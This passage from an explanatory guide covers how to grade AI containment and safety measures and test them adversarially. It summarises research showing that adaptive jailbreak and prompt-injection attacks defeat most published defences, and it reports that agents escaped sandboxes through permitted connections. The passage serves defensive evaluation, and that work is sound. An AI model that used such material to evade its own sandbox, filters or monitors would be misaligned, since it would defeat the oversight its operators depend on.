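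**Does it depend on the adversary not knowing about it?** Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the grader assumes that the adversary has a full description of the measure but not its keys. Any protection that disappears under this assumption is worth little. Pistole's complaint that the testers knew the TSA's protocols is therefore weak, since anyone who flies often can learn a good deal about how a checkpoint works. Hidden alarms are a partial exception. A decoy file that alerts the defender when opened may catch an intruder who doesn't know it is there, so it deserves some credit, but only until the secret gets out.

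**Does the measure burden attackers or legitimate users more?** If each of a company's 200 developers sees 50 permission prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, together they spend about 14 working hours a day on prompts. An outsider who has planted a harmful instruction only has to get it past one glance from a tired developer.

The slow scrambling of stored passwords is the opposite case. A site stores each password in scrambled form, called a hash, and can choose a method that takes, say, a tenth of a second. A user barely waits at login, but a thief who steals the file and tries a billion guesses on the same kind of computer needs more than three years. NIST advises sites to make the method require as much computation as is practical and to increase that amount as computers get faster.

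Asking how much a measure inconveniences users helps identify measures to remove, and measures that people will remove themselves if nobody else does. It cannot distinguish a barrier from friction, because a good barrier may be very inconvenient, as disconnecting an agent from the internet is for its users.

The table applies the four questions to some familiar measures.

| Measure and adversary | Gain if it disappears | Does patience defeat it? | Does it need secrecy? | Who pays more | First sorting |
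|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt, malicious user | None | One click does | No | Honest users | Theater |
| Permission prompt, outsider acting through inputs | A somewhat better chance per attempt | Yes, as attention fades | No | Honest users | Weak friction |
| Password composition rule, attacker who guesses | A few guesses | Yes | Partly, since it relies on the attacker not knowing users' habits | Honest users | Theater |
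| Service on a non-standard port, attacker with a scanning program | A short search | Yes | Yes | About even | Close to theater |
| Throttled network path, unattended program | Hours or days | Yes | No | About even | Friction |
| Token that has expired, thief who finds it afterwards | Use of the account | No | No | Attackers | Barrier |
| No network path, hijacked agent | The ability to send data out over the network | No | No | Honest users, who lose online features | Barrier |

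### The objection that nothing is impossible

Many security engineers would object to the last column on the grounds that any measure can be defeated. A state agency can bribe an administrator, a researcher can find a flaw in a hypervisor, and a mathematician can discover a faster way to break a cipher. On this view, every barrier is just friction that an attacker with enough resources can overcome, and calling it a barrier makes people overconfident.

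The engineers are right about the facts, and the definition of a barrier already allows for them in its stated assumption. But barriers and friction still differ in two practical ways.

One difference between friction and a barrier is whether time and money bring an adversary steadily closer to the goal. They do with friction, since somebody who has copied half a file over a slow connection needs only as much time again to finish. A barrier leaves only a search that may find nothing, and somebody who has spent ten years guessing a good encryption key has made no noticeable progress.

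Measures also differ in how the effort needed to defeat them grows as the defender adds protection. If a procedure has *k* steps and each takes the attacker *c* units of effort, defeating it takes *k* × *c*, and one more step adds *c*. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so one more bit doubles the search.

If AI makes attacks 1,000 times faster, a procedure with five steps that each took an expert an hour will take 18 seconds in all. To restore the five-hour delay, the defender would need 5,000 steps, and honest users would probably have to go through them too. A defender who relies on a secret key can offset the same speedup by making the key ten bits longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and users are unlikely to notice. If attacks become a million times faster, 20 extra bits are enough.

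The same is true of passwords that a computer picks at random. NIST assumes that thieves with a stolen password file can try many billions of guesses a second. At ten billion, they could try every eight-character password from a standard keyboard in about eight days. Trying every password of 15 lower-case letters would take about 5,300 years.

The growth rate is also an assumption, and it can turn out to be wrong. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models discovered a new algorithm. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are the US standards for encryption keys and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Both use mathematical components of a fixed size, and their stronger versions use more of them. The algorithm shows that if designers enlarged each component instead, security against quantum computers would grow much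 more slowly than experts had believed.

A group of 21 cryptographers who assessed the work found no practical threat to either standard. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. So an attack today takes no less computation than before, but one way of strengthening the system is now expected to help less. A grade should state how much computation an attack takes now and how fast that amount grows as separate claims, because one can change without the other.

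Most containment measures can't be strengthened by degrees, the way encryption can with a longer key. A cable, for example, is either there or not. The grade for these measures has to rest mainly on the assumption behind them.

### The assumption behind each barrier

The grader should write the assumptions behind each claimed barrier beside it, in words specific enough for somebody to check. Most assumptions concern mathematics, code, configuration or a physical gap, and a barrier often relies on several at once, so an adversary can get past it if any one is false. An expiring token, for example, works only if its signature is hard to forge, the program that reads the date has no error, and an administrator set the lifetime to minutes rather than months.

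#### Hard mathematics

Encryption and digital signatures assume that nobody knows a fast way to solve a particular mathematical problem. That assumption partly failed for HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography, then found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

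The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. Experts had expected a full break of the smallest version to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack needs about 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes.

But the computation needed for the new attack still grows exponentially with key size, so larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size restores the original security but removes much of HAWK's appeal, and the scheme soon left NIST's competition, according to the French report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user lost protection.

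The evidence for HAWK's assumption had been that capable people looked for a weakness and found none. That is still evidence, but its value depends on who looked, for how long, and with which models. A grader who relies on it should record all three, with a date.

Cryptographers measure a cipher's security margin by attacking deliberately weakened versions of it. The widely used cipher AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still completely impractical and doesn't work on the full cipher. A grader could test a sandbox in a similar way, adding features or loosening settings one at a time until a model gets out, and conclude that the sandbox has little margin if one small change was enough.

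#### Correct code

Virtual machines, containers and network filters all depend on the assumption that their software contains no error the adversary can find and use. The strongest support for this kind of assumption comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating system core that keeps programs apart. The original paper, *seL4*, presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel meets its specification. According to seL4's website, whole classes of common programming errors therefore cannot occur in it.

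The developers are unusually clear about what the proof leaves out. At first they had to assume that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, hardware and startup code were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a further tool now checks the compiler's output on some types of processor. Hand-written assembly, startup code and the handling of the processor's caches still depend on careful human review. Some proved properties hold only on certain platforms or in certain configurations, so a grader has to check the particular installation.

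The proof also doesn't cover timing channels, in which one program passes information to another through how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes tests on common processors that lacked the instructions needed to clear some of their internal state, which made certain timing channels impossible to close. Adding delays in software helped, and researchers are working to include timing in the proofs. For now, the claim that seL4 keeps two programs apart is well supported for ordinary reading and writing, but much weaker if the programs cooperate to leak a secret slowly.

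Few companies run their agents on anything like seL4. Their barriers usually depend on millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct. Small components deserve as much suspicion as large ones. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in 2026 through flaws in the only outside connection they were permitted to use.

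#### Correct configuration

Misconfiguration can leave a container open to escape even when its software has no flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) concludes from escape tests that containing a capable agent takes "careful and correct configuration" of the container software and the systems around it.

Even a well-configured container is usually a weaker boundary than a virtual machine. MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a security guide for device designers, explains that containers share the kernel, or core, of one operating system, and that a kernel generally offers more places to attack than a hypervisor does. In *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*, raesene (2022) notes that, according to Microsoft's own guidance, process-based Windows containers are not a security barrier. A grader can check the vendor's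 guidance in a few minutes, and would need a very good reason to rate a measure as stronger than its vendor does.

Configuration is also the easiest of these assumptions to break by accident. A developer can loosen a setting with one line, and everything keeps working, so nobody notices. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules amounted to nearly the same thing. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A grader who checked those settings in the spring would have had a wrong answer by the summer, so the assumption needs an automatic check that runs every time the settings change.

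#### A physical gap

An air gap depends on the assumption that no cable, radio or other connection links the computer to the outside. This is the easiest of the four assumptions to verify, because someone can inspect the machine and remove its wireless hardware. It doesn't depend on any mathematics being correct, and a software flaw can't add a physical connection.

But a computer that nothing enters or leaves is useless. Somebody has to bring in tasks and updates and take out results, and whatever they carry crosses the gap. A capable model may also influence the people who read its answers. Marchand and colleagues excluded the persuasion of operators from their escape tests, so their results can't be used to estimate that risk. The claim that the model "cannot send data over a network" is the one to grade as a barrier. The rules for what people may carry across and who checks it are separate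 measures, and most will turn out to be friction.

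## Testing a measure as a determined attacker would

Sorting measures on paper only predicts how well they will hold, so the grader checks the prediction by having people or models try to defeat them. Security engineers call this penetration testing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the parties agree on goals and rules. The testers then gather information about the target and list its likely weaknesses. In the attack phase they try to exploit those weaknesses, and if they gain access, they usually go back to gather more information. Reporting runs alongside the other phases, with testers keeping logs as they go and writing up the results at the end.

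Financial regulators have developed a much longer procedure for banks that matter to the wider financial system. In the European Union, it follows the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). A bank has up to six months to choose the systems it will test and hire the testers. An outside company studies who might attack the bank, and the bank selects at least three scenarios. The testers usually spend two or three weeks on a detailed plan and then at least 12 weeks attacking the bank's live systems. Writing reports, reviewing the attack with the defenders and planning repairs can take another 18 weeks or more. The whole process can therefore take over a year, although the attack phase may last only three months. Banks normally repeat the test every three years.

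British regulators have run a similar program since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes much the same sequence of preparation, threat intelligence, attack and closure.

A company testing a sandbox can usually work much faster, but it faces the same choices, and any careless choice makes the measure look stronger than it is.

### Choices that can inflate the grade

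The ECB requires at least one "flag" for each system in a test, a specific objective that the testers must try to reach. For a containment measure, reaching the flag should require the ability that the measure is meant to remove. If a container is there to keep source code inside the company, the grader can put a marked file in it and ask the testers to get that file to an outside server. A grader who only asks them to break out of the container may give the measure a high grade when nobody does, even if the code could still leave through an approved address, as users' files could in Claude Cowork.

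The parties also need rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints they set before a security test starts. The ECB's rules, for example, forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. Scarfone and colleagues add that organizations tend to avoid techniques that could disrupt their systems, although attackers don't limit themselves this way. These limits are sensible, but they leave some routes untested. Suppose a company puts its network proxy off limits because other teams depend on it. If it then reports that its network containment held, it is taking credit for a part nobody attacked. It could have the testers attack a copy of the proxy instead, although Scarfone and colleagues warn that copies usually differ from the real system and that this can hide flaws.

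In both banking programs, only a small group inside the bank knows that a test is under way. If the people who watch for attacks know, they will probably watch more closely than usual, and the result will overstate their everyday performance. Scarfone and colleagues note that open tests are cheaper and less risky, while secret ones better reflect everyday security. Secrecy matters most for measures that depend on human attention, such as permission prompts, and makes little difference when the measure is a missing network path.

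Testers should know everything the attacker is assumed to know in the adversary statement. If a company gives them only a login because that seems more realistic, the grade will partly measure their ignorance. The ECB lets banks give testers extra information because real attackers may have months to study a target and don't have to obey the law. In its experience, banks learn more from a test when they tell the testers more.

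Testers also need to decide how much access to start with. In an "assumed breach" test, they begin with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. Scarfone and colleagues describe tests that start with access ranging from an ordinary employee's to an administrator's. The Bank of England finds it valuable to simulate highly privileged insiders, because this tests controls inside the network, where defenses may be weaker than at the edge.

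For an AI agent, an assumed breach means the attacker already controls the model, so the testers start with a command line inside the sandbox. Without this assumption, they may spend the whole test trying to hijack the model through planted text, and the container would get a good grade although nobody had attacked it. The ECB's solution is to let the bank give stuck testers a "leg-up", which is access to the next stage. The bank should not hand them the flag or switch off security controls, and it has to log the help. The grader should then record that the outer measure held for as long as the testers spent on it, and grade the inner one separately.

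The time limit should also come from the adversary statement. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that testers usually have limited time, while attackers can take as long as they need. If the adversary has six weeks and the testers had two days, the report can say that the measure held for two days, but shortening this to "the testers could not defeat it" is careless. When a model carries out the attack, its token budget and the number of runs matter more than the number of days.

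A test needs a rule for stopping safely and a rule for when it is finished. Scarfone and colleagues suggest stopping when the next step would cause damage, which still shows that the damage could occur. The grader should count such a stop as a success for the attacker. Otherwise, the test should end when the testers have reached every flag or used up the agreed time and budget. Ending it early because the measure held for the first week can make the measure look stronger than it is.

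After a successful attack, the company repairs the measure and has it tested again. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which draws on 13 tests, observes that quick fixes often leave underlying weaknesses in place and advises firms to check that repairs work. Repeating the old attack isn't enough, because the repair may block only that attack. Testers need to know what changed and have time to look for a way past it. A certificate from an earlier test can't replace this retest. Under TIBER-EU, the authority issues its attestation once it has approved the repair plan, so the attestation confirms that the bank ran a proper test, not that the repairs work. The ECB gives no pass or fail.

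### Why fixed lists of attacks overrate a defense

Many developers of AI defenses test them only against a fixed list of attacks that somebody else has published. The list is cheap to run and gives a precise number, but that number can differ greatly from what a real adversary would achieve. For a given defense and set of tasks, the success rates must fall in this order:

average attack on the list ≤ best attack on the list ≤ best attack that exists

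An adversary needs only one good attack, while a test with a fixed list usually reports the average over its attacks, so both steps in the inequality favor the defense. The gap grows if developers trained on the same or similar attacks, because the defense may have learned to recognize those examples and little else. The listed attacks also worked against some earlier system, and nobody designed them for this one.

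*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the gap can be. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked 12 published defenses. Some protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and others against prompt injection. The team used automated attacks that adapted to each defense, and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

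Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| How the defense works | Defense | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
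| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Checks text with a separate model | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, and Data Sentinel reported missing almost no attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching provide the clearest comparison. When Nasr and colleagues ran a benchmark's own fixed attacks against these two defenses, the attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Adaptive attacks then succeeded over 95% of the time on the same benchmark against the same defenses, so the difference came from the attacks.

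In the tests of MELON, knowing the defense's design raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but an attacker without that knowledge still succeeded about three times in four. Testing MELON only against attackers who didn't know its design would have made it look somewhat stronger, though still weak.

Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defenses, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is better than the others. They also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that would be, so the results reveal little about how much friction each defense adds. They accept that separate checking models can still stop unsophisticated attackers. All 12 defenses try to influence or inspect what a model reads and writes, so the study provides no evidence about virtual machines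 or missing network paths, though the lesson about fixed lists applies to testing those too.

On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, one automated method succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison slightly favors the participants because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people. It is also more than a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since then. A careful grader would still use both human and automated attacks, because a defense that survives one may fail against the other.

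### What a standard benchmark adds

Adaptive tests make products harder to compare. If one team breaks a filter in a week and another team fails to break a rival filter, the first filter may be weaker or its attackers may be better. A standard benchmark avoids this problem by using the same attacks on every system.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe an unusually well-documented example. MLCommons is a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI. Its researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. They put each request to eight open models twice, once in plain form and once after rewriting it with known jailbreak techniques. They used 12 techniques and reported results for 11, because their automated judge could not handle the last one properly. The main measure is the "resilience gap":

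resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely. Three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. For violent crime, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

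The plain requests are particularly useful because, without them, a reader could not tell whether an attack had caused an unsafe response or the model would have given one anyway. All the models also faced the same requests, judge and grading rules. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

But the benchmark allows almost no adaptation. The attacker sends one message and cannot try again after seeing the response, whereas a determined attacker would notice that an approach was failing and change it. The researchers chose the attack settings that worked best on three models, only one of which was among the eight they later graded. A model could score well because it recognized the style of a known jailbreak or failed to understand the rewritten request. Maple and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these explanations from real robustness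 using their results.

A buyer can compare systems only within a single release of the benchmark. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, but the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since then. Maple and colleagues warn that the newer, lower figure is not direct evidence that models have become safer.

A grader can use a standard benchmark to reject weak measures cheaply. If a filter fails against known attacks, the grader has little reason to pay experts to attack it. A filter that passes still needs an adaptive test before the grader gives it a high grade.

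### Checking that the test works

When testers fail to defeat a measure, the measure may be strong or the test may be broken. The people who built the measure and those who paid for the test have little incentive to investigate a good result, so the test plan should include checks that the test works.

The most useful check on whether testers can find flaws is to give them deliberately weakened versions of the measure. Suppose a company prepares ten copies of its container, each with one flaw of a kind that administrators introduce in practice, and mixes them with unmodified copies without telling the testers which is which. If the testers escape from nine of the ten weakened copies and none of the others, their failure against the real container is evidence that it lacks similar flaws. If they escape from only three, they could easily have missed such a flaw in the real one. The planted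 flaws should vary in difficulty, because testers who find an obvious flaw may still miss a subtle one.

Running the attacks with the measure switched off also helps. If they succeed 2% of the time with a filter and 3% without it, the attacks are poor and the filter has done almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues found that the same kinds of attack worked on models with and without prompt-based defenses.

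Every task in a test must also be solvable. A missing file or a server that never started can make success impossible, and the resulting score of zero looks just like perfect containment. The simplest proof is for somebody to complete each task with a known solution before the test begins. SandboxEscapeBench, a set of container-escape tasks, illustrates this precaution. MLCommons did something similar by keeping only requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models. This proof applies to the weakened copies and any intermediate steps, but not to the real measure, because nobody can prove in advance that a way through it exists.

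Somebody then has to read the transcripts. A model may reach the flag because a tester left the password in a script, which wouldn't be there in real use. The grader should discard that run, fix the script and repeat the run. But if the model took an unexpected route that does exist in the deployed product, the success counts and may be the most valuable finding of the test. Failed runs need reading too, because a crash or a wrong command from the test software can look like a successful defense.

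The same caution applies to automated judges. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because attackers can fool an AI judge. On 859 responses labeled by humans, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses even from a perfectly safe model, yet the benchmark reported 18.65% as unsafe under attack. The judge must have raised fewer false alarms in the benchmark, so a reader can't use the published error rates to correct the result. Maple and colleagues themselves advise against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

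A model used as the attacker may refuse to attack, which human testers rarely do, and poorly designed software will record each refusal as a successful defense. If a model refuses in 120 of 200 runs against a container and escapes in 8, its success rate appears to be 4%, but it is 10% in the 80 runs where the model tried. The grader should report refusals separately and, where possible, use a version of the model without safeguards, since a real adversary may have one.

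A model can also give up early without refusing. It may try two obvious ideas, declare the container secure and stop after using a tenth of its token budget. The grader can find such runs by comparing the tokens used with the tokens allowed, and restart them with an instruction to continue. If a model known to be good at hacking cannot escape from one of the weakened copies, the problem is probably its instructions, its tools or its willingness to try.

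### What the report must disclose

A later reader may face a different adversary or use a newer version of the measure. To judge whether the result still applies, that reader needs to know:

- the objective, the adversary and the exact version and settings of the measure
- what the testers knew, where they started and any extra access they received
- which attacks the rules forbade and which components nobody tested
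- who the testers were, whether they worked for the company, and which AI models they used, with safeguards on or off
- the time, attempts and token budget they actually used, as well as the limits
- every success and failure, with refusals and discarded runs counted separately
- how somebody decided what counted as a success, and how often that judgment was wrong
- the results with the measure switched off and on the weakened copies
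- any repairs made since, and whether the testers attacked the repaired version.

Much of this is already standard for banks. The ECB requires the testers' report to list the flags they reached and missed, the attack paths that worked and failed, departures from the plan, and any help the testers were given. Its attestation must also state the number of days of active testing and identify any critical functions in scope that went untested.

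Maple and colleagues set a good example of disclosure. They had meant to exclude any model that helped create the attacks, but later discovered that one of the eight models had helped. They kept it in the results, explained that its involvement might make it look less resilient than it was, and estimated that removing the affected attack would not change its grade.

A report can include all of this without explaining how to repeat an attack. MLCommons publishes its methods and overall results but reserves the attack prompts and code for authorized auditors and researchers. This protects the test and makes misuse harder.

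If the company with the coding agent reported only that "our red team found no way out", the result would be almost useless to anyone else. A report others could use might state, with invented figures, that three outside testers started with a command line inside the container, knew its full design and used a commercial model with safeguards off. In 15 working days and 400 runs, 30 of which ended in refusal, they never got the marked file out. They escaped from nine of ten weakened copies, and the rules did not allow them to attack the network proxy.

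## What repeated attempts do to the odds

An adversary who fails once can usually try again, so the grader has to convert the success rate per attempt into the chance that at least one attempt works.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the outcome of one has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case the adversary gets through at least once:

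chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the chance of success per attempt, *p*, is 1%, the adversary has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, a 63% chance in 100 and a chance of over 99% in 500. When the number of attempts, *k*, is much smaller than 1/*p*, the chance of at least one success is close to *k* × *p*, so ten attempts at 1% give just under 10%.

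The same arithmetic applies to an automated judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge mistakes 1% of failed attacks for successes, at random. Over 100 attempts on each target, it will report at least one success on about 63% of the targets that nobody broke.

### Why an average is not enough

Testers usually calculate *p* as an average over many targets, such as test tasks or separate installations of a measure. Two measures with the same average can differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attempts. In the table, each attempt against the first measure has a 1% chance of success, whatever the target. For the second measure, each attempt has a 10% chance of success on a tenth of the targets and no chance on the rest.

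| Attempts on each target | Share broken, all targets at 1% | Share broken, a tenth at 10% and the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

For a given average success rate, the formula gives the largest share of targets that could break. Variation between targets lowers that share because many of the successes fall on weak targets that have already broken. A weak target still has a 90% chance of breaking within 22 attempts.

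Repeated attempts tend to get past friction eventually, wherever it is used. A barrier with gaps tends to hold wherever its assumption is true and fail quickly where it is false, for example where an administrator has misconfigured it. If a barrier fails at a tenth of a company's installations, the company can find and repair those, but uniform friction needs a different measure.

Testers should therefore plot successes against attempts for each target separately. After 100 attempts per target, the first measure would show about one success on each target, while the second would show about ten on each weak target and none on the others.

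### Results for prompt injection

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's report on its tests of the model, gives results on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Anthropic announced newer models that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for 100 attempts, but for an older model. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate, as if all targets were equally hard.

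| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | Formula's answer for the longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% | 99% |

The Opus 4.5 row comes from an earlier test, so it is not directly comparable with the others. It does clearly show that some targets were harder than others. If all had been equally hard, almost none would have survived 100 attempts, but more than a third did.

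Fable 5.1's results fit the formula almost perfectly. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which gives 1.0% at 15 attempts. When success is this rare, 15 attempts give about 15 × *p* whether the risk is spread evenly across targets or concentrated in some of them. That is too few attempts to distinguish the two, so the fit doesn't show that the targets are alike. Anthropic's breakdown shows that the risk is concentrated. At 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and never in other tool use.

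The choice of attacks also matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic's results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate was 4.8%.

VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was using a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in every case by then. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later tests of this kind. If this test also used 14, a single scenario changes the result by about seven percentage points.

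Anthropic's coding tests show why a grader should be careful about concluding from a flattening curve that the remaining targets have a barrier. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and a stronger version then did the same. The results below are for models with extended reasoning and with probes, which scan what an agent reads for hidden instructions.

| Model | First attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
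|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Against the first attacker, Opus 5 looked like the mixed case. If every attempt had the same 0.39% chance of success in every scenario, about 22 scenarios would have broken, but only 11 did. The stronger attacker then broke all 40, including the 29 that had withstood 200 attempts each. Those 29 therefore had friction that the first attacker couldn't overcome, but no barrier. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Its rates are therefore not forecasts of real attacks.

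A single product can also combine models with very different odds. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger test without probes, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, all through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The average describes neither model well, and Anthropic could not use it alone to identify which model to fix.

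### Survival curves

A success rate after ten attempts doesn't show whether most successes came on the first attempt or the tenth. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, measured the difference with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

Their automated attacker plays a malicious user who wants an AI agent to carry out a harmful task. It makes a plan, which Talokar and colleagues call a strategy, and pursues it for up to ten turns of conversation, adjusting when the agent refuses. It tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts. If *S* is the number of the first strategy that succeeds, three functions describe the results:

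- survival, Sur(*s*) = Pr(*S* > *s*), the chance that a target is still unbroken after *s* strategies
- discovery, Dis(*s*) = 1 − Sur(*s*), the chance that it has broken by then
- hazard, *h*(*s*) = Pr(*S* = *s* | *S* ≥ *s*), the chance that strategy *s* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed.

They summarize the discovery curve in one number, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), by adding up its values:

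RMJD(10) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

Suppose an attacker tries ten strategies against each of two measures. Against the first measure, the first strategy breaks half the targets and later strategies break no more, so the RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Against the second, each strategy breaks a further 5% of all targets. The total also reaches 50%, but the RMJD is only 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 0.50 = 2.75 because the attacker needs more attempts to get there. RMJD depends on the maximum number of strategies chosen, and a score over ten strategies provides little evidence about a thousand.

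Survival analysis can also include targets that didn't break during the test. Researchers call these "censored" and record only that they lasted until testing stopped. This is most useful when testers spend more time on some targets than others. Suppose 10 of 100 targets fall on the first attempt, the testers run out of time for 40 others, and 5 of the remaining 50 fall on the second. A simple count gives 15% broken. Survival analysis multiplies the survival rates for the two attempts, 90% and 90%, to get 81%, so it estimates that 19% would have broken by the second attempt. This estimate is reliable only if the 40 dropped targets were about as hard to break as the 50 that were tried again.

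Talokar and colleagues tested five models, whose ranking by resistance stayed roughly the same however many strategies the attacker had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant and Qwen3-Next the least. With ten strategies, the attacker succeeded on 26–32% of prompts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83–87% against Qwen3-Next, depending on whether the prompts named the tools to use. These models are now about a year old.

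Hazard helps distinguish friction from a barrier with gaps. If every target has a 1% chance of yielding to each attempt, the hazard stays at 1%. In the mixed example, it starts at 1% and falls below 0.4% by the eleventh attempt, even though nobody has strengthened the measure, because most of the weak targets have already broken. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, found a similar decline. Attacks that adapted to refusals usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions if they succeeded at all, so further revisions helped the attacker little.

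### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Users may send billions of prompts, far more than a company can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast failures that may never occur during testing. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so they learn something even from prompts that have never produced the response.

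Most of the risk comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, the most dangerous 1 in 10 prompts succeed at least once in 100 million tries, the most dangerous 1 in 100 at least once in 10,000, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 at least once in 100. The number of zeros halves at each step, so extending this pattern gives one success in 10 for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000, although nobody has tested that many prompts. More precisely, −log(−log *p*) for the worst of *n* prompts rises in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

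Misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk from 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider set of tests, the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is a large error, but the forecast is still more useful than a report of no failures.

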